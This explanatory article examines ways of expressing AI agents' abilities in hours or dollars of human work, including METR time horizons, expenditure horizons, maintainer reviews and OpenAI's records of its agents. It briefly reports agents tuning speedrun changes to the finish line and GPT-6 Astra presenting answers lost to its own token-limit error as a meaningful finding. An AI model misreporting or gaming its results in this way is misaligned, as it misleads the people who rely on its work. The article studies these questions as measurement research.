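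Mapping index scores to time horizons is most tempting when METR's suite can no longer measure the best models. Anthropic has published its own version of the index, which includes results from internal benchmarks. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reads the values off Anthropic's chart and maps them to a 50% horizon of 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The second figure is an extrapolation, since no task in TH1.1 is that long. The post also predicts an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours for Mythos Preview, which is within the suite's range. Naam argues that horizons extrapolated from index scores greatly overstate the length of real research tasks an AI can complete.

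The index is more reliable for describing the pace of progress, because that requires no conversion. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. When the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months, the same as METR's estimate on TH1.1 for models released since 2023. The agreement is not independent evidence, since the five-point rule came from METR's horizons.

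The two measures agree less well on how much progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI puts the acceleration at 90% on the index and 40% on METR's time horizon. The two figures would be about equal if each point on the index always corresponded to the same number of doublings in time horizon. The estimates also use different sets of models, which may explain some of the gap.

METR has used the index itself because models now saturate its suites quickly. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes METR's investigation at Anthropic, which found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. Readers can understand "twice as fast" without knowing what an index point is.

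### Giving people and agents the same hours

RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, directly compares people and agents on the same open-ended machine-learning problems. Evaluators plot each side's score against the time it has spent, rather than recording a pass or a failure. The two curves cross at the time budget where people overtake agents.

In a July note on what it calls the expenditure horizon, METR (2026) reports that agents did better than people at low budgets and worse at high ones, both in RE-Bench and in PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark. METR explains this with a model based on apple picking, in which the apples are possible improvements. Agents quickly find the improvements within their reach and then run out, while people work more slowly but can reach more of them. This would explain why running an agent twice doesn't double the gain, since the second run mostly looks for the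 same improvements.

"Agents are ahead at first and people are ahead later" is easy for a non-specialist to understand, and a single time horizon doesn't show this pattern. But an hour is not the same resource for an agent as it is for a person. An agent can take many more steps in an hour, and the cost of that hour depends on the model and how many computers it uses.

Developers have since kept the human scores but mostly dropped the curves. In a survey of ways to measure ability, METR (2026) gives the example of the system card (technical report) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. For each of several AI research tasks, the card lists a score a person reached after a set time, such as 8 or 40 hours, and an agent can pass by beating it. A pass at 8 hours doesn't show whether the agent would still be ahead at 16 hours.

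The comparison also stops working if agents outperform people at every budget, because the curves then never cross. METR suggests reporting a cost ratio in that case. If a person needs $1,000 to reach a certain score and an agent needs $50, the ratio is 20. This measure remains meaningful however good the agent becomes.

Even when two success-rate curves cross, a small shift in either one can move the crossing point enormously if they run almost parallel. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* used METR's data to estimate the task length at which people's success rate overtakes an agent's. The figure in the title is more than 800,000 years. Assuming that well-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks brought the crossing for Claude Opus 4.5 down to 35.9 minutes.

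### Converting to money

The expenditure horizon replaces hours with dollars, which can cover wages, the cost of running the model and the computing time for experiments. METR defines it as the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the agent achieves more, and above it the person does.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 successive records, cutting the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes. METR (2026) had explained in an April note that such contests are useful because they resemble real AI research and leave a long record of human effort.

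METR first estimated what an improvement costs when people make it. Two leading contributors estimated that six of their records, which together made training 9.8% faster, had taken about 140 hours, or 14 hours for each 1%. Most of the time had gone into ideas that failed. METR also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the effort behind every record from the code and discussions. METR then raised the model's estimates by 58%, because they had been too low for the two contributors' six records. This gave about 16 hours for each 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

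Six models then started from record 78, each with up to $10,000 for running the model and its experiments. METR repeated the timings of their solutions to remove lucky results. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to have made no real progress, so their expenditure horizons were $0. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest, at $3,300, with a speedup of about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 was second, at $2,300, with a speedup of about 1%.

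A horizon of $3,300 is the budget at which a person and the agent achieve the same result, so the agent saves nothing at that point. It saves money at smaller budgets. For example, an agent that achieves a 1% speedup for $1,000 saves $1,500 if a person would cost $2,500 for the same speedup.

Dividing $3,300 by the hourly wage gives 22 hours of human work. This is not comparable with a 22-hour time horizon, which measures the chance of completing many different tasks rather than the gain from a budget on one problem. METR also finds the conversion awkward because experiments made up 70% to 90% of the agents' costs in most runs.

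The result depends heavily on the estimated cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Raising the assumed cost of human work tenfold lengthens Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold, and the two models' ranking reverses at the lowest assumed cost. METR's estimate of that cost is uncertain because it relies on a correction based on six records and omits most of the earlier research that contributors drew on. It also excludes contributors' computing costs, which were modest, while the agents' costs include computing.

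Some of the agents' gains were also of limited use. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Several of the rejected changes were tuned so closely to the contest's finish line that they probably would not have helped elsewhere.

These figures may seem odd next to Redwood Research's estimate that models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, but the work is different. An agent can stop once it finishes a typical time-horizon task, whereas the speedrun has no set end point, and earlier contributors had already found many of the easy improvements.

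The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* notes that METR did not test the newer models Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. The dollar figures therefore describe an earlier generation of models. They also cover only agents working alone, and a person working with an agent might do better than either would alone.

### The four methods side by side

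| Method | What evaluators measure | What they assume | What the unit tells a lay reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRIDGE | Models' passes and failures on each task | Tasks that are equally hard for AI take people equally long | A familiar length of work, which nobody may have timed |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, mapped to hours | Models' scores on many benchmarks | One number describes ability, and its link to METR's horizons holds for new models | Which model is stronger; the hours are a rough translation |
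| RE-Bench | Scores of people and agents after the same number of hours | An hour is a fair budget for both, and the people are good representatives | Who is ahead after a given time on these problems |
| Expenditure horizon | Agents' improvement per dollar, set against an estimate for people | The cost of human improvement is known and steady | The budget above which a person is the better buy on this problem |

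## Experiments on whether the hours carry over to other work

All four methods measure performance only on the tasks that evaluators used. A firm that wants an agent to do its bookkeeping, or a government preparing for cyberattacks, needs to know whether the hours also predict performance on other kinds of work.

An agent's horizon on other work may differ in level from its horizon on METR's suite, meaning it is shorter or longer. It may also differ in growth, meaning it doubles at a different pace. Sometimes human time hardly predicts whether the agent will succeed, and then there is no useful horizon to compare.

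### Other subjects

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) compares time horizons across fields, using existing benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming, computer use and video, along with data on Tesla's self-driving software. METR chose benchmarks for which it could find published scores for many leading models and make some estimate of how long the tasks take people.

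Many of the published scores were a single percentage for the whole benchmark, which is not enough to determine both the position and the steepness of a success curve. For these, METR assumed the same steepness as on its own tasks (a fall of about 0.6 in the log-odds of success for each doubling of human time) and looked for the horizon that would produce the published score. When METR tried this method on its own suite, the results were usually within 25% of the original horizons and always within a factor of two.

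The human times were rougher than METR's own. For one set of mathematics problems, Thomas Kwa of METR attempted the questions with a timer running. For a practice version of the AIME, a three-hour contest with 15 questions, Kwa assumed the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest.

| Field | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
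| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | About the same |
| Tesla self-driving | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | None that METR considered meaningful | None |

The short horizons for computer use probably had more to do with imprecise mouse control than with difficult reasoning. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the two benchmarks in that row, attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. A gap of 40 to 100 times is five to seven doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was about two years behind.

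Later models did much better at computer use. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 completed 75% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark, compared with about 72% for people, so the 2025 gap is a poor guide to how far computer use lags today. Physical work was still far behind in January, when METR estimated in a note on limitations that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

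The video benchmarks failed in a different way. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that slow decline continued, its success rate would fall to 50% only on videos longer than 1,000 minutes. This doesn't mean the model could do 16 hours of human work, because a question about an hour-long film may depend on two short scenes, and a person with a video player can skip to them.

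METR found the same problem with SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with real prices. A job's price did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 would succeed, even though price should reflect how many hours the job takes. This surprised METR because the jobs seem similar to those in its own suite, and in January 2026 it still had no explanation.

METR therefore set a minimum steepness for the success curve. If doubling the human time changes the odds of success by a factor of less than 1.28 for most models, equivalent to a b of 0.25, METR considers the relationship between human time and success too weak for a time horizon. GPT-5's b on TH1 is 0.565, well above the minimum.

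METR uses these results to answer the objection that its figures cover only software. On its results page, METR states that other fields show similar exponential trends but different absolute horizons, which it expects to range over several orders of magnitude. This is reasonable as a claim about the shape of the trend, since METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, but the pace of growth varies widely. A horizon that doubles every three months, as on the practice AIME, grows 16-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 20 months grows by about half.

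METR also warns that its sample may favour fields where models are improving quickly, because people tend to build benchmarks for skills that models are about to acquire. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks hardly test. Predicting when agents will reach a given horizon in either occupation would require measuring both their current horizon there and how fast it is growing.

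In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models can complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. METR's estimate on TH1 for models released since 2023 was 165 days, or about five and a half months. This suggests slower growth in cybersecurity than in METR's mix of tasks, but the Institute's estimate predates Claude Mythos Preview and the other models of 2026, so it cannot show whether the difference has lasted.

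### Thousands of tasks from ordinary jobs

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test that covers work METR's suite leaves out. They took task descriptions from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and used GPT-4 to select those on which a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time. They then wrote 12,078 specific examples of 6,648 tasks, in fields including management, law, health care and building maintenance.

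Five models from a pool of 41 attempted each example. People with experience of the job then rated every answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would receive it. A score of 7 meant the answer was just good enough to use without editing, 8 meant it matched an average worker's, and 9 meant it was better than an average worker's. The human times are the raters' estimates of how long the task takes a person, not measurements.

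Across all models and tasks, 60% of answers scored 7 or more, about 50% scored 8 or more, and 27% scored 9. Task length mattered surprisingly little. The table compares the fitted curve with one that Mertens and colleagues fitted to METR's original data. Each curve pools all the models in its dataset.

| | Job tasks | METR's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Change in log-odds when human time rises tenfold | −0.27 | −1.08 |
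| Fall in the odds of success when human time doubles | 8% | 28% |
| Success on tasks ten times longer than those with 60% success | 53% | 34% |
| Ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon | Over 100,000 | 19 |

Fitting each model separately, rather than pooling the data, gives steeper curves on METR's tasks, which is why the last ratio is larger than the four to six that Kwa and colleagues reported. On the job tasks, separate fits did not make the curves much steeper.

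The study's title refers to what the slope of the curve means for workers. If the curve is steep, progress is like a crashing wave, and AI goes from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding within a short period. If the curve is flat, progress is like a tide, and success rises slowly on short and long tasks together.

A flat curve also makes an hours figure very unstable. On the job tasks, doubling the human time lowers the log-odds of success by only 0.081, far below the 0.25 that METR requires. An agent that succeeds on 50% of tasks of a given length would therefore double its 50% horizon if its success rate at that length rose by just two percentage points. With GPT-5's steeper curve on METR's tasks, the rate would have to rise by 14 points.

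This explains a result that looks alarming at first. Mertens and colleagues found that the length of task at which the leading models reach any given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, faster than most of METR's estimates. Yet between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the leading models' success on 1.5-hour tasks rose only from about 60% to 70%. In log-odds the gain is:

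log(0.7 / 0.3) − log(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.44

Dividing the gain by 0.081 gives 5.4 doublings in 15 months, or one about every 2.8 months. With GPT-5's steepness, the same gain would be 0.8 of a doubling and the doubling time about 19 months, so the short doubling time mostly reflects the flatness of the curve.

The problem is clearer at a higher standard. The failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years at the 7-point threshold, and only every 3.2 to 4.5 years for answers better than an average worker's. But the doubling time in hours fell from 2.7 months to 1.6, which suggests faster progress. Mertens and colleagues recognise that an almost flat curve can give a very short doubling time with hardly any extra automation, and they prefer to report the change in success rates.

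They also checked whether the flatter curve had a trivial explanation. METR's suite includes tasks of a few seconds that nearly every model passes, but leaving out the shortest tasks changed the suite's slope only from −1.08 to −0.99. Poor estimates of human time could hide a relationship, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole difference.

Their preferred explanation is that METR's software problems have more definite answers than most office work. That can't be the full explanation, because the slope for computer and mathematical jobs in their data was −0.29, almost the same as for all jobs together. They could not distinguish the slope from zero in half of the 22 job families.

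The form of the test may matter as much as the subject. Each prompt contained all the necessary information, and the models had to answer in no more than 700 words, without opening files or consulting anyone. In a real job, much of a three-day task may be finding the information that the prompt supplied. The word limit could also have hurt performance on long tasks, but that would have made the curve steeper. Also, 84% of answers were under 600 words.

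For written tasks like these, the study gives no reason to revise the level or growth rate of METR's time horizon. Hours are a poor way to summarise the results, because a two-point improvement could double the horizon. An employer would learn more from a figure such as "usable without editing in 70% of cases".

### Messier tasks and stricter marking

METR's tasks are also tidier than most software work. Kwa and colleagues (2025) examined this by scoring the longer tasks for "messiness". They gave each task one point for every feature it had from a list of 16 that are found in real work but often missing from evaluation tasks. These include surroundings that change while the agent is working, irreversible mistakes, and limited resources.

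The tasks scored 3.2 on average, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. After they controlled for how long the tasks take humans, each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower.

With a curve as steep as GPT-5's, a fall in success rate from 50% to 42% shortens the 50% horizon by about a third, from 137 minutes to roughly 92. This is a rough illustration, because the estimated effect of messiness comes from earlier models. It would also be unsafe to extrapolate it to a research paper, which is messier than anything in the data.

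Models did worse on messier tasks, but when Kwa and colleagues split the tasks into messier and less messy halves, models improved at similar rates on both. This is some of the best support for METR's view that the growth trend can carry over to other work where the level does not, although even the messier half was tidier than most office work.

Automatic tests also check only part of what makes work acceptable. In August 2025 METR gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. The agent succeeded on 38% of them by the projects' own tests, but when METR staff reviewed the code as a whole, they judged that none of it was ready to use as it stood. Even the working solutions had gaps in testing or documentation, or fell short of the project's standards for formatting and quality.

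The agent never succeeded under the stricter marking, so it had no 50% horizon and METR could not express the drop in its performance in hours. The experiment also provides no information about how horizons grow over time, because it covered eighteen attempts by one model from early 2025.

METR followed this with a larger review in March 2026, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) Four maintainers of three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes that AI agents had written. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests.

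Maintainers do not always agree with one another, so METR also showed them changes by human programmers that the projects had accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them. The figure of about half already allows for this strictness. If that rate applied to an agent that scored 72% on SWE-bench Verified, about 180 of its 360 successful repairs would be good enough to accept.

The finding means that a time horizon based on passing tests is too long for someone who wants code they can accept without changes. It does not show that agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. They had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and revise, and some of the rejected changes might have needed only a few more minutes of work.

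The maintainers' approval rate rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic test scores, but METR considered this result much less certain than the difference in level between the two.

There is good reason to expect some slowing. Developers train models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards it for success. Developers can therefore train models on anything that evaluators can mark automatically. METR observed in January that it is hard to write automatically marked tasks that don't overestimate real performance, because this amounts to making more realistic training tasks than the AI companies do.

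If training improves performance on tests faster than on other work, the gap between them will widen, and estimates based on tests will get the growth rate wrong as well as the level. In its comparison of fields, METR wrote that it did not know whether real tasks differ from benchmarks by a constant factor or in their rate of improvement. Company records of agent success point to much shorter horizons than METR's suite does, and Naam argues that these horizons are also growing more slowly.

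### Tasks that call for judgement

Some work has no test, not even a lenient one. For example, a researcher choosing what to study next may wait years to find out whether the choice was good. Kinniment and colleagues included such tasks in METR's November 2026 update because AI companies would have to automate them to automate AI research.

In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

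Even so, performance on the design task has improved. METR rates the results of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", whereas the best results a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This need not contradict the first finding, since a design can presumably meet a minimum standard without being one that an evaluator would want to use.

Evaluators can't calculate a doubling time from these labels, because nobody knows whether the step from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is larger or smaller than the next one, and the labels do not correspond to amounts of human time. An evaluator could time people as they design evaluations, but those times would be useful only if longer design tasks were harder for models in some regular way.

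The judgement tasks therefore change neither the level nor the growth of METR's horizon. They show that a model can have a horizon of many hours on tasks with clear answers and still produce nothing experts want on a task without a clear answer. Matt Putz of METR expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on work that is hard to verify. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often questioned how much benchmarks reveal, welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised by the results.

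### Whether developers finish sooner

The studies so far test agents working alone. METR has also tested whether people get more done with AI, first in a randomized trial by Becker, Rush and colleagues, published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced developers chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for about five years on average. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

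The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. This is a strong reason not to rely on people's impressions of how much time AI saves them.

The result fits quite well with time horizons, though many readers took it as evidence against them. The tasks took around two hours on average, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes. The developers also knew their code thoroughly. On METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, and at those ratios a maintainer's two-hour task would take a newcomer 10 to 36 hours. Measured in the hours that METR uses, most of this work was far beyond what the model could be expected to complete alone.

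The trial does not revise the level or the growth of the horizon, because it measures time saved and not tasks completed.

METR began a second trial later in 2025 with newer tools, and its estimates no longer show a slowdown. The roughly ten developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more). For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals are consistent with no effect, but METR believes the true savings were larger, and its *Progress Report* (2026) describes the speedup from recent models as material.

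METR gives two reasons for distrusting the raw figures. Some developers declined to take part, and some kept certain tasks out of the trial, because they expected AI to speed up that work and did not want to risk having to do it without AI. Suppose AI would cut five of a developer's ten one-hour tasks to 20 minutes each and make no difference to the others. AI would save a third of the total time, but if the developer kept those five tasks out of the trial, the measured saving would be zero.

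The other reason is that many developers now run several agents at once. Someone who starts three one-hour tasks together and finishes them all in 90 minutes has worked twice as fast as before. But each task took 90 minutes, so a trial that compares times per task would record a 50% slowdown.

METR now regards this design as unreliable and is looking at alternatives, including automatic analysis of coding agents' transcripts. The transcripts could also show how much of their own time users spend on each task, which METR would need to know to convert horizons into time saved. That time may not fall in proportion as horizons grow, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure may then take its user longer to resolve.

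## Records of AI at work, sorted by human time

Coding agents leave a transcript of each session, so a company can check how often the agents did what its staff asked. OpenAI has done this for its researchers and sorted the results by how long each task would take a person, and Google has published a similar chart. Both imply much shorter horizons than METR's. The latest models' horizon on TH2 is about a work week, presumably at a 50% success rate, yet OpenAI's agents fail more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

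### How OpenAI judges its agents

In an approach OpenAI described in September 2026, an AI classifier searched researchers' sessions with coding agents for evidence of whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the time a human would take, which was estimated, not measured. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

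OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could have skewed its success rates substantially. For example, if a quarter of the two-to-four-hour tasks had uncertain outcomes and the agents succeeded on 46% of the rest, the true success rate would be between 35% (if all the uncertain tasks failed) and 60% (if they all succeeded).

The September figures also count tasks as successes when the researcher helped. The researcher stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If agents had succeeded on 40% of all tasks of that length, for example, they would have completed fewer than 20% without help.

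OpenAI's November report gives success rates for tasks that agents complete on their own. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam says the report also uses an updated method. The percentages in the two reports therefore don't form a single trend.

### Nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks

The November figures show a large improvement in seven months:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 | Increase in the odds of success |
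|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2.9 times |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 3.6 times |

Two success rates are enough to draw a rough logistic curve like METR's. The middle of each band on a logarithmic scale is 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 39 minutes, exactly one doubling apart, so the steepness is the difference between the two log-odds. In October it was:

b = log(0.46 / 0.54) − log(0.35 / 0.65) ≈ 0.46

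The same calculation for March gives 0.69. The two curves imply these horizons:

| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Both curves are much steeper than METR's minimum of 0.25, and GPT-5's steepness on TH1, 0.565, lies between theirs. Human time therefore seems to predict success on OpenAI's assignments, whereas it hardly did on the written job tasks that Mertens and colleagues tested. Part of this relationship could be an artefact, because the classifier may give longer time estimates to tasks when the record shows an agent struggling. Agents would then appear to fail more often on longer tasks.

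The kind of work matters even more than its length. Three of the rates below come from OpenAI, and the other two come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
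| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

On October's curve, a drop from 79% to 25% would take a roughly 40-fold increase in human time. Some of the difference may come from length, if monitoring tasks tend to be shorter. But a person may also spend three hours monitoring a training run because the run takes three hours, and then the time is a poor measure of how hard the work is. A manager at OpenAI trying to predict whether an agent would succeed would probably learn more from the kind of task than from its estimated length.

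OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In October its agents failed 65% of the tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours. This result is compatible with the announcement, because "can carry out" doesn't specify a success rate and many everyday assignments are not well defined. But someone who read only the announcement would probably expect an agent to complete a day's work reliably.

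### Google, Epoch AI and the Remote Labor Index

Google DeepMind published its chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon. By Naam's reading, the chart shows Google's agents succeeding 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes. Naam's equivalent figure for OpenAI is 16 minutes, adjusted upward to account for ambiguous or unsolvable assignments and faults in the agents' tools. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't show growth.

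Epoch AI tested agents on its own staff's work and judged the results as it would judge an employee's. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. But according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

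One failure shows why the partial score is misleading. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. Someone would have had to notice the mistake, rerun the experiment and rewrite the conclusions, no matter how many other requirements the work met.

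Epoch AI repeated the test in November with six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest on its capabilities index. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

This result slightly understates what agents can do, because Epoch AI had already removed a simple charting task from the test after Fable 5.1 began producing acceptable charts on most first attempts. Epoch AI now partly automates charting in its daily work. If it keeps removing tasks once agents can do them, the remaining tasks will always make agents look incapable.

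*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed set of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis, with working times from the freelancers who were paid to do them. The median time was 11.5 hours and the mean was 28.9 hours. An agent succeeds if reviewers judge its work to be at least as good as the freelancer's.

In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra.

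GPT-6 Astra is also one of the models for which Faisal reported the work-week horizon. With a 50% horizon of 39 hours and a curve as steep as GPT-5's, it should complete about 73% of tasks that take a person 11.5 hours. It scored much lower on the index, which shows that a horizon measured on one set of tasks can be a poor guide to performance on another. Much of the freelance work in the index is visual, while METR's suites consist mainly of software tasks.

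### Why the figures are so far apart

The sources differ in nearly every slot of the sentence that gives a time horizon its meaning:

| | Human time | Who chose the tasks | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's TH2 | Timings and estimates for people new to the project | Evaluators | Reaching the task's pass mark |
| OpenAI | Estimates | Researchers, in the course of their work | Completing the assignment without help |
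| Epoch AI | Not used in the score | Epoch AI, from its staff's regular work | Meeting the standard for an employee |
| Remote Labor Index | Hours that the freelancers spent | Researchers, from completed freelance projects | Work at least as good as the freelancer's |

Most of the gap between METR's and OpenAI's figures may come from whose working time they describe. OpenAI's September report refers only to the time "a human would take" and doesn't specify whether that human already knows the company's code. If the estimates describe an experienced OpenAI researcher, they will be much shorter than METR's times for the same work. On METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. At those ratios, a task that takes an insider 2 hours 13 minutes would take a newcomer between 11 and 40 hours.

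So the 50% horizons of METR and OpenAI might describe roughly the same ability in different units, though METR's ratios come from only a handful of tasks in one repository. The gap at 80% is harder to explain with these ratios. They would convert an insider's 16 minutes to between 1 hour 20 minutes and 4 hours 48 minutes, but METR's 80% horizon is probably at least six hours.

Context affects the agents as well as the time estimates. Lee points out that workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks, their goals may change along the way, and sometimes nobody is sure at first what needs doing. METR acknowledges similar differences in the passages that Witkin quotes from its 2025 paper. For example, none of the original tasks required an agent to work with or compete against other agents. An employee can ask a colleague which of two datasets is the right one, but an agent may have no way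 to find out.

Some workplace assignments are impossible regardless of length, because the request is ambiguous or a tool is broken. These assignments reduce the 80% horizon proportionally more than the 50% horizon. If 10% of assignments failed for such reasons, an agent would have to complete 89% of the others to succeed on 80% overall. On GPT-5's curve, this would cut the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to 11 and the 50% horizon from 137 minutes to 104.

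Researchers also choose what to delegate, which could raise or lower the success rate. They may give agents routine work that they expect to go well. But when an extra attempt takes little effort, they may also try assignments that they expect to fail, and those failures still count against the agent. By October more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once at their daily peak.

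The results also depend on how success is judged. TechRadar reports that assignments at OpenAI that looked complete could contain mistakes that took people considerable effort to correct. If the classifier missed some of these mistakes, OpenAI's success rates are too high. Stricter marking would also shorten METR's horizons.

No published data separate these causes. To do that, someone would have to time both OpenAI researchers and outside engineers on the same sample of real assignments, then give agents those assignments with and without the background the researchers already have.

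### Naam's case that the gap is growing

Naam argues that charts like METR's are misleading about real work. Evaluators need tasks that a program can mark, so they favour clear-cut problems over the messy ones that make up much of a job. Naam compares the company data with 80% horizons predicted from the Epoch Capabilities Index and finds the predictions are 33 times as long as OpenAI's horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

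Multiplying out gives predicted horizons of about nine hours for the OpenAI comparison and six for Google's. These are extrapolations, not METR measurements, and they rely on a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling. An error of five points in the extrapolation would double or halve the gap, but no plausible error of this kind would remove a 33-fold difference.

Naam acknowledges that METR expected some gap because it measures people who have little context, but thinks a 33-fold gap is too large to explain that way. If lack of context accounts for a factor of 5 to 18, by METR's ratio, a factor of about two to seven remains, which Naam's point about messiness could well explain.

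A constant gap would matter much less than a growing one. Closing a 33-fold gap takes about five doublings. If workplace horizons doubled every 3.6 months, as they do on TH2, they would reach the benchmark's present level in a year and a half. If they doubled every 19 months, it would take about eight years. Naam's most important claim is therefore that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

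Of the two rough horizons calculated from OpenAI's two bands, the 80% horizon fits this claim, since it barely grew between March and October. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, only slightly slower than METR's trend, so by that measure the gap is growing slowly, if at all. The two horizons grew at different rates because agents improved on long assignments while still failing many short ones, which made the success curve flatter.

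The 80% calculation is also fragile because it extends the curve to tasks less than an eighth as long as the middle of the shorter band. If the March success rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 16% instead of 13%, the 80% horizon would have been about 3 minutes in March, and its doubling time would have been 3 months instead of 19. Naam's estimate is more reliable because it uses more detailed data than these two bands, but five months of data from one company are still a weak basis for a long-term trend.

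The changing mix of assignments also makes the trend harder to interpret. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may reflect changes in what researchers delegate. If half of the requests are for monitoring training runs, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and half are for writing code for the systems that run models, where they succeed 25% of the time, the overall success rate is 52%. If monitoring then grows to 80% of requests, the overall rate rises to 68% with no improvement in the agents.

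OpenAI's September report found that technical help and monitoring were among the uses that grew most between January and August, and agents do unusually well at both. If these tasks also became more common within each band of human time, OpenAI's figures overstate progress, which would strengthen Naam's case. But the same report says that researchers were delegating more higher-level work. Harder assignments within a band would hide some of the agents' improvement and make the gap appear to grow faster than it did.

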